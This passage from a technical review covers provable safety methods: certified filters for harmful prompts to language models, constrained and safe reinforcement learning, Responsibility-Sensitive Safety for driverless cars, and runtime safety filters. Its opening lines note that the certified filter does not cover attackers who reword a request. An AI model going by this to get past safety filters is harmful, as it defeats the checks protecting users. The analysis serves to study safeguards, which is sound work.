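The argument works for a language model of any size because, like randomized smoothing, it doesn't depend on the model's internals. But it doesn't cover attackers who reword the request, or requests the filter would have missed anyway. Checking shortened versions of each prompt also increases false alarms, since the filter can wrongly flag any version of a harmless prompt.

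Such methods are still a small part of the field. Cullen and colleagues found in 2025 that certification research focused heavily on classifiers and ℓp limits, and that its projects had "remained at low levels of technology readiness", meaning far from practical use. They attribute this partly to a lack of production-quality code and of information that would help companies choose between methods, such as how much computing each needs. If they are right, nobody has tested most of these guarantees against an attacker outside a laboratory.

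## Safe reinforcement learning algorithms

A reinforcement learning agent learns which actions are bad partly by trying them, and each action changes the situation it faces next. An industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a product this way could damage itself or injure someone before it learns not to. Researchers have therefore designed learning algorithms with proven limits on the harm an agent can cause.

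### Constrained decision processes

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, the type of model that ACAS Xu's designers used to compute its advice. The agent receives a numerical reward at each step and looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually without knowing the probabilities of the next states. Most algorithms discount rewards by a factor γ per step, so a reward *t* steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

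A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to each step and a limit *d* on the expected total:

J_C(π) = E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] ≤ d

Here π is the policy and C₀, C₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps. For a warehouse robot, the cost might be 1 for each step in which the robot touches a shelf and 0 otherwise.

With the separate limit, the designer doesn't have to decide how many deliveries would offset a collision. That choice can be hard to get right. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty for costs from the reward of a simulated four-legged robot. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5, it avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward.

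### Three meanings of "safe"

A limit on expected cost constrains only the average. If the warehouse robot may average one step of contact per run, it can brush a shelf for one step in every run, or avoid contact for 99 runs and then push against a shelf for 100 steps in the next. Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a contact at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start.

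"Safe" can also mean that the finished policy never enters an unsafe state, or does so with at most a stated probability. This rules out the occasional long crash, but it does not limit how many shelves the robot hits while it learns.

The strictest definition of safety also rules out violations during training. The agent's first action must then be safe, even though it hasn't learned anything yet, so the designer must supply some knowledge in advance. This matters mainly for agents that learn on real machines or with real people, because a crash in simulation does no physical damage.

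Algorithms can also mix these properties. Some limit the expected cost of every policy they try during training, without ruling out any particular crash.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is one of these mixed cases. Achiam and colleagues presented it as the first general-purpose method of its type "with guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". It trains a neural network through small updates. Before each update, the agent runs its current policy and records the results. These data show how well the current policy meets the constraints, but an updated policy will visit somewhat different states and may meet them less well.

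CPO estimates the new policy's cost as if it visited the same states as the old one. It then picks the update with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. To keep the estimates roughly right, it also requires the new policy to stay close to the old one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, may not exceed a chosen number δ when averaged over the visited states.

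The theorem limits how wrong the cost estimate can be. If the update meets these conditions exactly, then

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²

The number ε is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, that would result if the agent took one action from the new policy and then went back to the old one. The divisor (1 − γ)² accounts for how small changes build up. With γ = 0.99, roughly the next 100 steps matter. The new policy can depart from the old one at any of them, and each departure can affect the costs of the 100 or so steps that follow, which gives a factor of 10,000.

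With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess over the limit is

√0.02 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001 ≈ 140

If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a total discounted cost above 100, so the theorem is true in this example but rules nothing out. Reducing the excess to 1 through δ alone would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller. Smaller updates would also reduce ε, so δ probably wouldn't have to shrink that much, but ε is hard to calculate for a robot because it is a maximum over every possible state.

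Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that provably keeps every policy within the limit by adding a safety margin that grows with the size of the change. When γ is close to 1, the margin is so large that the policy can hardly move, so they dropped the margin and accepted possible violations. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the method but has the same problem, because its bound also loosens as γ approaches 1.

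The implemented algorithm departs further from the theorem. It replaces the cost constraint with a linear approximation and estimates everything from samples, whereas the theorem ignores estimation error. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may produce a policy that exceeds the cost limit, and they added a recovery step that only reduces the cost. They also recommend applying the limit to a larger cost that adds the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

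### Simpler methods and Safety Gym

The main alternative to CPO is the Lagrangian method, which puts a price ν on cost and subtracts the priced cost from the reward. After each update, the price changes to

max(0, ν + α(J_C − d))

so it rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while the policy is under it. The constant α sets how fast it moves. This is easy to program, but it guarantees nothing about the policies along the way.

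Achiam and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated robots. In one task, the robots earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower strip. In another, they collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO kept unsafe behavior close to the allowed limit in every task. The Lagrangian method usually settled near the limit eventually but exceeded it during training. One four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its unsafe behavior rose sharply before the penalty had increased enough to curb it.

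This ranking was reversed on Safety Gym, a harder set of tests that Ray, Achiam and Amodei, then at OpenAI, released in 2019. In these tests, simulated robots have to reach goals and push objects in cluttered spaces. The Lagrangian methods mostly kept costs near the limit, while CPO usually exceeded it, which the researchers attributed to errors in CPO's approximations. The result is more credible because Achiam was one of CPO's inventors.

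The Safety Gym results contradicted the natural reading of the theorem, that CPO stays within its limit throughout training. They did not contradict the theorem itself, because its bound is too loose for such results to violate. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists CPO among the algorithms that "ensure safety only at convergence", which is harsher than the 2017 description but seems fair.

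A more recent comparison also partly favours simple methods. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat without going too low. Their algorithm did better than CPO on both safety and reward, but better than a Lagrangian method only on safety. An ordinary algorithm with a fixed penalty did about as well as theirs when they chose the right penalty, which varied a lot from task to task. This suggests that the advantage of the more elaborate method is that it needs less tuning.

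### SafeOpt and its confidence bounds

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is designed to avoid all violations during learning, with high probability. It handles a simpler problem than CPO. An engineer wants to tune a controller on the real machine, and each trial runs the machine with one setting *x* and returns a noisy measurement of the true score, f(x). A setting is safe if f(x) is at least some threshold *h*, and the engineer must find the best setting without trying an unsafe one. Researchers have used SafeOpt and its variants to tune flying robots, and have proposed them for electrical stimulation of the brain.

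The engineer gives SafeOpt at least one setting known to be safe. SafeOpt then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best guess μ(x) of the score for every setting x, with an uncertainty σ(x). The uncertainty is small near settings already tried. SafeOpt treats μ(x) − βσ(x) as a lower bound on the true score, where β sets how cautious the bound is.

The original version of SafeOpt also assumes a known Lipschitz constant *L*, the steepest slope the score can have. Suppose the threshold is 10, the lower bound at a safe setting is 16, and the score changes by at most 3 per unit. Every setting within 2 units of it is then safe, because the score there is at least 16 − 2 × 3 = 10. SafeOpt picks its next trial from the set of settings shown to be safe in this way. Among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, it tries the one whose score is most uncertain.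 As data accumulate, the lower bounds usually rise and the safe set grows.

All of this depends on β. If β is too small, the true score can be below the supposed lower bound, and the algorithm will classify dangerous settings as safe. The theory gives a valid value:

β = B + a term for the noise, the data so far and the accepted chance of failure

*B* is an upper bound on the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm of *f*. This norm measures how large and how jagged *f* is compared with the smoothness that the Gaussian process assumes. The engineer has to know *B* before the first trial.

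### What implementations did instead

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined how people had used SafeOpt and its variants. Every implementation they knew of had replaced the theoretical β with a rule of thumb, typically a constant of 2, 3 or 4, because the older formulas for β gave confidence bounds so wide that the algorithm could hardly explore. The proof does not cover a hand-picked constant, so these implementations had no safety guarantee.

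To test whether this matters, the team ran SafeOpt on an artificial function with a norm of 10, 10,000 times for each of three ways to set β. For two of them, the team calculated β with a newer, tighter formula and an accepted failure rate of 1%.

| How β was set | Runs with an unsafe trial, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Calculated with the true norm, 10 | 0 |
| Calculated with a wrong norm, 2.5 | 1,338 |

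The theorem's guarantee holds in the middle row, where its assumption is true. In the last row, the same formula fails in 13% of runs because one input was wrong.

These results come from simulations, and the failure rate depends heavily on the function. In a related test on 100 artificial functions, the bounds with β = 2 failed for about 27% of data sets on average, but the standard deviation between functions was larger than that average. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have reported success with hand-set constants on real machines. Those successes are evidence about the constants used in those experiments, but they do not support the theorem, which assumes a different β.

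To restore the guarantee, an engineer has to find *B*, an upper limit on the norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, could not find a way to do this. Mathematicians have many formulas for the norm, but none of them turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper limit, and those based on a function's values at a limited number of points generally give lower limits. A very large *B* may make the uncertainty so wide that the safe set never grows, and nobody has a good sense of what counts as very large. Finding *B* by trial and error would risk the unsafe trials that the algorithm is meant to prevent. The paper concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of such algorithms in practice while they rely on a bound on the norm.

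### Replacing the norm with a slope

Fiedler and colleagues propose a repair called LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization). It ignores the Gaussian process when deciding what is safe, and uses only the measured score *y*, a cap *E* on the measurement noise, and the steepest slope *L*. A new setting is safe if

y − E − L × distance ≥ h

If the measured score at a tested setting is y and the noise is at most E, the true score there is at least y − E. If the slope is at most L, the true score at a new setting can be lower by at most L × the distance between the two settings. For example, with a measured score of 16, noise of at most 1, a slope of at most 3 and a safety threshold of 10, every setting within about 1.7 units of the tested one is safe. If the assumptions are true, this guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability.

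The Gaussian process still chooses which safe settings to try, but a bad model can now only waste trials. This resembles the heater in the first section, where a simple rule enforced the limit whatever the learned policy did. The drawback is that LoSBO has not been proven to find the best setting it could safely reach, although it did well in the team's simulations.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that the noise cap and the slope are also unknown, and that the slope is about as hard to estimate as the norm. The objection has some merit, because when Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt, they obtained the slope by measuring the artificial function directly and adding 10%, which an engineer cannot do with an unfamiliar machine. Estimating the slope from trials would not help, because those trials would already have to be safe.

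But the original SafeOpt also needed a bound on the slope, so the repair removes the norm assumption without adding a slope assumption. A slope bound is also easier for an engineer to assess. Physics or a detailed simulation might support or refute the claim that one more unit of gain cannot lower the score by more than 3, but few engineers could say whether the norm of the same function is below 10. The 2025 paper instead estimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe.

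### Learning on a race car

Vignola and colleagues apply similar mathematics to whole policies. Their algorithm learns how a machine moves and represents its uncertainty by randomly sampling many models that fit the data. Each new policy must keep its expected cost below a slightly tightened limit in every sampled model. With enough models, at least one is probably close to the real machine, in which case the policy also stays within the original limit there. The guarantee covers every policy during training, but it limits only the expected total cost, so a policy may still reach some unsafe states.

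The proof again assumes a known bound *B* on the norm, and the number of versions it requires grows exponentially with *B*². For a machine with four state variables, at *B* = 3 and 95% confidence, it requires at least 200 million versions. Vignola and colleagues describe this as a worst case and report that far fewer were enough in practice.

In a test of the idea, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind a pile of tyres, making 60 decisions per second. The car started from a policy trained on recordings of real driving and kept learning on the track. Over three repetitions, it improved its driving and kept the penalty for collisions within the limit. A version that relied only on the average prediction had higher penalties. The result is encouraging, particularly because the learning took place on hardware, but the theorem does not cover it, because the proof is for Gaussian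 processes and the car used a group of neural networks.

### Humanoids, drones and a stated gap

Mestres and colleagues, at the California Institute of Technology, moved closer to practical robots by training policies for a humanoid that walks, crawls and squats, and for a small drone that dodges obstacles. At each update, their algorithm follows the direction of greater reward as closely as it can while satisfying an inequality meant to keep the cost within its limit. They prove that, with high probability, any violation of that limit during training is no larger than the bias in the estimates plus an error that shrinks as the agent runs more episodes.

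Their paper describes the gap between this theory and the experiments. The experiments used fewer episodes per update than the theorem requires and step sizes that do not meet its conditions. The learning techniques also introduce biases for which the team has no tight bounds. In the crawling task, the height limit changed during training, which the analysis does not directly cover.

The shortfall in episodes is probably very large, because the required number grows in proportion to the number of parameters in the policy. Suppose a policy has 100,000 parameters, each term in the gradient estimates is at most 1, the tolerated error is 0.1, and the chance of failure over 1,000 updates may not exceed 1%. The formula then requires about 490 million episodes for every update.

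Discounting causes another problem. The team wanted to limit the probability of any violation in an episode, but a direct limit tended to stall learning, so they limited an expected cost instead. Without discounting, the cost limit also caps the probability. If an episode contains 0.05 unsafe steps on average, at most 5% of episodes can contain one. With discounting, late violations count for less, so the cap on the probability is looser. For the humanoid's 500-step episodes, a γ of 0.99 would turn a 5% cap into one of about 150%, which has no effect. A tighter cost limit can restore the guarantee, but it makes the robot more cautious.

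Even if the experiments had met every condition, the theorem would have applied only to the simulator, because all the training took place there. The team randomly varied friction, disturbances and sensor errors during training to prepare the policies for real conditions, then ran them on the robots without further learning. The drone avoided moving obstacles and stayed inside its arena. The robot tests are experimental evidence about one drone and one humanoid, and would be equally good evidence without the theorem.

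In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use sample runs to estimate how likely a trained policy is to break its safety constraints. They assume that runs during training are representative of runs in deployment and call this assumption "trivial", but their introduction lists differences between training and deployment among the obstacles to safety. This assumption may well be the one most likely to fail, even though it is mathematically simple.

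### Assumptions in 66 cybersecurity papers

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined how realistic such assumptions are in 66 prominent papers that apply reinforcement learning with neural networks to cybersecurity tasks, such as defending a network or finding flaws in websites. Two reviewers assessed each paper and gave it the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases.

The deployment assumptions were judged realistic in 47 papers, partly unrealistic in 9, and unrealistic enough to prevent real use in 10. In some papers, for example, the system defended an abstract graph instead of a network, or needed a constant supply of accurately labelled data during live operation. Only 6 of the 19 papers with unrealistic assumptions acknowledged the problem.

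This was the least common of the 11 faults that the reviewers looked for. In 36 of the papers, the training did not fully account for changes over time, most often because it assumed that an attacker would never change tactics. Most of these papers report performance rather than safety proofs, so the figures are only indirect evidence about guarantees.

McFadden and colleagues also showed that a small assumption about who moves first can greatly affect a defender's performance. In a simulated network of 13 machines, a defending agent and an attacker take turns, and the best possible score is 0. A defender trained to move first scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. A defender trained to move second lost much less from the switch, falling from −15.8 to −21.0. Real attackers do not take turns, and a designer might easily have treated the order as a detail of the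 program.

### Where reinforcement learning works in service

Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, find that reinforcement learning with neural networks tends to succeed where the agent can practise extensively, often in an accurate simulator, and where conditions change little afterwards. Their example is an agent that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it in simulation and then froze it, so it did not learn while racing. Many developers can avoid the hardest safety problem this way, because a frozen agent cannot cause harm by exploring. Freezing is less suitable for health apps that adapt to each user, since people differ and their needs change.

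In 2016 Google described software that learned from operating records and recommended settings for the cooling equipment in its data centres. Human operators could accept or reject the recommendations. Two years later, Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, announced that a new version was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose those expected to use the least energy. Energy savings averaged about 30%.

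Google's announcement describes engineering precautions instead of a proof about the learning algorithm. The software discarded actions whose effects it could not predict confidently. It checked the rest against limits the operators had written, and the local control system checked them again before carrying them out. Google also kept the software within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, which reduced the savings. Operators could switch back to the ordinary automatic controls at any time.

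These precautions rely on the temperatures and pressures that operators already know their equipment can tolerate, rather than on the norm of a function or the largest cost difference over all states. Cooling also allows time to recover from errors, because a large building usually warms slowly enough for the ordinary controls to take over. There is much less time to intervene when a humanoid robot loses its balance or a car brakes too late.

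## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for driverless cars

When the car in front brakes hard, a driver has a second or two to react, so there is no time for an outside operator to take over, as operators could with Google's cooling systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that comes with a safety proof. They worked at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems that Intel bought that year.

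"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars", the 2017 paper that proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, argued that road testing alone could never show that a driverless car was safe enough. It estimated that human drivers cause about one death per million hours of driving, and that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this on the road would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software.

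### A promise about blame

No car can avoid every crash. If other cars surround it on a motorway, for example, it cannot escape when one of them steers into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore promise only that the car will never cause a crash and will compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. They base this promise on the legal duty to take reasonable care.

They start from five common-sense rules:

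- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

Most of the paper turns these into distances, speeds and required responses. The first rule is the simplest to formalise. A rear car is at a safe distance if the gap is at least

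d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at *b* or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than *B*. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the front car travels while braking to a stop. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

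Suppose one car follows another, both travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour). The rear car takes 1 second to respond, accelerates at up to 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. The required gap is 20 + 1.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 metres.

If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make what the paper calls a proper response. It may accelerate at up to *a* during the response time, then must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. When the gap reaches *d*, there is just enough room for this even if the front car brakes as hard as the rule allows. The cars therefore cannot collide during the proper response, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too small.

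Like the heater's limit in the first section, this rule is an invariant that holds whatever a learned planner outputs, so it can serve as a safety filter. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) analyses this arrangement. When several cars are nearby, the planner calculates a limit for each one and applies the strictest.

### Cautious and realistic settings

The required gap depends heavily on the assumed braking. The table keeps the other values from the example.

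| Own braking, at least (m/s²) | Front car's braking, at most (m/s²) | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 84.7 m |
| 4 | 8 | 62.6 m |
| 6 | 8 | 40.6 m |
| 4 | No limit | 87.6 m |

The common advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front gives a gap of 40 metres at this speed. A car that leaves 63 or 85 metres in heavy traffic encourages other drivers to move into the gap, and would then have to slow down to restore it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks traffic.

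Assuming stronger braking reduces the required gap to about 40 metres but weakens the safety guarantee. If the planner assumes braking of at least 6 metres per second squared and a wet road allows only 4, then in the worst case the gap is 22 metres too short and the car hits the stationary car in front at about 13 metres per second (30 miles per hour).

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set the values. That seems sensible, since the choice depends on how much risk and delay the public will accept. But it means the proof cannot establish how safe the car is until regulators decide what counts as reasonable braking.

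### Hidden children and swerving cars

RSS also has to define reasonable behaviour for people the car cannot see. A car that had to be able to stop for a child running out from behind every parked car could hardly move, so the rules do not require it to allow for a hidden pedestrian dashing into the road. Similarly, a car with a green light may drive at normal speed past someone waiting at a crossing. If that person steps out too late for the car to stop, the car hits them but is not responsible under the rules, and the guarantee still holds.

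In some crashes, nobody involved is responsible. For example, a car may be following another at a safe distance when the front car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The following car may then have no room to stop or swerve. To be sure of stopping in time at 30 metres per second, it would need a gap of about 45 metres, even with very strong brakes and an instant response. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject such a gap as impractical because drivers on motorways often leave much less.

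These exceptions are reasonable for assigning blame, and a driverless car would probably be unusable without them. But passengers and pedestrians are likely to care more about whether they get hit than about who is at fault, so the specification leaves out part of what people mean by safety.

The paper also proves that no collisions occur if all road users follow the rules, a result it calls "utopia". *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) considers it unrealistic to expect every driver to always comply. It instead uses the rules to judge whether a simulated car responded properly before a crash, which doesn't require universal compliance.

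### Perception errors

The proof assumes the car knows the positions and speeds of other road users, but a real car has to estimate them from its sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues analyze sensing errors separately, using probabilities. The car can miss a danger, or it can detect a "ghost" danger that isn't there and brake hard in front of other traffic. Their target is at most one safety-critical error in a billion hours.

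They propose three sensing systems that use different technologies and decide by majority vote. If each system has a probability of at most *p* of missing a danger, and the same for detecting a ghost, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most

6·c·p²

*c* measures how strongly the systems tend to fail together, and is 1 if their errors are independent. With p = 10⁻⁵ per hour and c = 1, the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. Engineers could then test each system for around 100,000 hours instead of testing the whole car for a billion hours.

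However, *c* can be very large. Suppose that whenever one system misses a danger, a second system has a one in ten chance of missing it too, perhaps because of fog. Both then fail with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per hour, 10,000 times the probability if their errors were independent. With *c* = 10,000, the bound rises to 6 × 10⁻⁶, or 6,000 times the target.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons to expect a small *c*. Radar works well in bad weather but can make errors around metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog affects both cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), but cameras tend to miss objects while lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't measure *c*. If errors were independent, two given systems would miss the same danger about once in ten billion hours, so confirming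 independence by direct observation would take even more driving than the scheme was meant to avoid.

### Ice, worn brakes and a gap in the formula

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), which came from a project that Intel funded, found that the following-distance formula can give too small a gap when the rear car has better brakes than the front one. The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so it misses a collision that happens while both are still braking.

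For example, if the rear car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the front car at 4, with the other values as before, the formula requires a gap of only 4.6 metres, but the cars need 9.6. The rear car gains 3.5 metres on the front car during the response time and is then travelling 7 metres per second faster. It gains another 6.1 metres before their speeds match. The original proof assumes that the rear car's minimum braking is weaker than the front car's maximum, but the statement of the result omits this condition. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for these cases and confirmed the original for common situations.

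Physical conditions are a harder problem because braking depends on the tyres, the slope, the road surface and the state of the brakes. The front car might brake on a cleared strip of road while the one behind slides on ice. Koopman and colleagues calculated following gaps for two cars at 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour), with a response time of half a second. When both can brake well, a typical gap is about 40 metres. If the rear car is on ice and the front car's braking has no assumed limit, the gap is 727 metres.

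No single following distance suits both conditions, so they suggest dividing the conditions a car might meet into many small regions, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, and proving a safe distance for each. The car estimates which region it is in and uses that region's distance. This allows shorter distances on good roads, but the guarantee holds only if the car identifies the region correctly, which it does only with some probability. They also list events that break the assumptions in any region, including a boulder that stops the front car abruptly and a lorry that spills a load of slime eels.

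*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) also objects that the original paper gives equations of motion but does not state the rules in formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences systematically. It offers a formal version of the rules. In *Vision Zero* (2019), Mobileye applied a variant of the method to cars with human drivers. The system would brake mildly and early to keep a safe distance. The paper argues that this need not reduce traffic flow, but its formal guarantee again requires everyone to comply.

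### IEEE 2846 and use in vehicles

The idea that an outside body should settle the assumptions has had some success. In April 2022 the engineering association IEEE published standard 2846, which defines a minimum set of reasonable assumptions that developers must consider in safety models for automated driving (IEEE, 2022). IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of whether to expect a pedestrian to jump sideways into the road at any moment. The standard is meant to be technology-neutral, so a developer can follow it without using RSS.

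Jack Weast of Intel, one of Koopman's co-authors, chaired the working group for more than two years, and staff from Waymo and Uber then took over its leadership posts. IEEE's *WG* page lists a 2025 amendment and separate 2024 guidance on implementation. The standard has therefore spread the practice of stating assumptions well beyond Mobileye, although a stated assumption can still be false on a particular road.

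Much less public evidence exists about RSS in vehicles. Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that Intel and Mobileye were running it in their test fleet of fully automated cars. No published crash record appears to show whether its guarantee holds in ordinary service, so the guarantee is best described as narrowed by its critics and largely untested in deployment.

### The Cruise accident

An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, involving a driverless taxi from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, shows a kind of harm that a rule about causing collisions does not address. Cruise is not known to have relied on RSS, so the accident is not evidence against the theorem.

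The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) describes how a human driver hit a pedestrian at a crossing and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran her over before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the first impact (Carrier Management, 2024). Afterwards the car failed to locate the pedestrian, whose body was mostly out of its lidar's view, and misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision. It could have made an emergency stop where it was. Cruise later recalled its software because the collision detection system could make a car pull over when it should stay still,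 according to a company statement published by Autonomous Vehicle International.

The most clearly avoidable harm therefore came after the first impact. RSS defines how to avoid causing a collision and who is responsible for one, and its proof assumes at each step that no collision has happened yet. RSS forbids a stationary car to start moving when the vehicle in front is too close. A designer could extend that rule to a person under the car, but it would work only if the car detected the person.

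The commission also accused Cruise of omitting the dragging from its first account and withholding full details for 15 days. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports.

### Safety cases

Developers of driverless cars now commonly rely on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can include proofs as well as simulations, track tests, hardware checks and operating data. The standard UL 4600, which the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover, but does not prescribe a design or a pass mark.

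A safety case suits problems like the one at Cruise better than a single theorem does, because reviewers can ask what the car does after a crash, who maintains the brakes, and how remote staff respond. But its conclusion depends on judgement, because no program can check whether a safety case has left out an important hazard the way a proof checker can check a proof for invalid steps.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses a safety case to argue that its cars pose no unreasonable risk, and assesses each new software release before deploying it. It then compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, partly to check that the process works.

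### Crash statistics

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates below are crashes per million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
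| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The first row implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. These differences are far too large to be chance, and they are much stronger evidence of safety in use than a theorem about following distances.

Waymo does not yet compare fatal crashes separately, because its cars have not driven far enough for it to detect a difference. The comparison excludes motorways and covers only cities with little snow. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures do not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive one. The benchmark also comes from police reports, which miss many crashes. Waymo corrects for this in the injury row, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. It does not correct the other two rows, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

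Among the types of injury crash with a reported percentage reduction, rear-end crashes had the smallest. Waymo had 88, compared with an expected 169, a reduction of 48%. RSS would separate the crashes in which a Waymo car hit another vehicle from those in which it was hit. Waymo's figures combine them because the company counts all crashes regardless of fault.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues were right that no one could soon drive enough miles to prove their target of one death in a billion hours. Waymo has still driven less than 1% of the 30 billion miles they calculated this would take. Their point about software changes also still applies, because Waymo pools crashes from many releases to get enough data. Its crash record therefore measures the fleet's average safety across those releases, and Waymo has to rely on its safety case to argue that the next release will be at least as safe.

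## Safety filters and backup controllers

A new release of a driverless car's software would be less worrying if a small component that never changed could overrule it. The heater in the first section had such a component, and the distance rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can serve as one. Engineers prove only that the machine stays safe as long as this component can intervene, and leave the learned controller unproved. Zheng and colleagues recommend this as a complement to testing and verification, because nobody can yet fully verify a realistic learned system. The main designs differ in how the component determines when to intervene.

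### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. It combines an advanced controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple backup controller, and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers certify only the backup and the decision module in advance, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains.

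The module has to switch while the backup can still save the machine. Suppose a drone flies towards a fence at its top speed of 10 metres per second, and the backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so the drone needs 10 metres to stop. If the module makes ten decisions per second, the drone covers another metre before the next one, so the module must switch once the fence is less than 11 metres away.

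In the traditional design, the backup keeps control forever once it takes over, so a single false alarm permanently disables the advanced controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to hand control back and to retrain the neural controller while the system runs.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to prove the backup controller safe in advance. At each step, the backup proposes a sequence of future commands. A module checks whether the advanced controller's next command, followed by that sequence, keeps the machine safe. If the check fails, the machine follows the last sequence that passed. In simulations, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands. The check still depends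 on a model of how the aircraft move.

### Shielding

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). The designer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events over time, and supplies a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm then builds a shield that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. The shield does not depend on how the agent learns.

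A good shield has to look ahead. Suppose a robot has enough charge for five moves and is four moves from its charger. One move in the wrong direction would leave it five moves away with charge for four. The battery would last four more moves, but the robot could no longer reach the charger, so the shield has to block the first move. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes the ideal as minimal interference, in which a shield acts only if the system would otherwise be certain to break its specification.

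In most of the 2017 experiments, shielding also improved learning. The main drawback Alshiekh and colleagues report is that shielding requires, in advance, an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. They argue that this requirement is unavoidable.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function *h* gives every state a number that is zero or more if the state is safe. The filter allows a command *u* in state *x* only if

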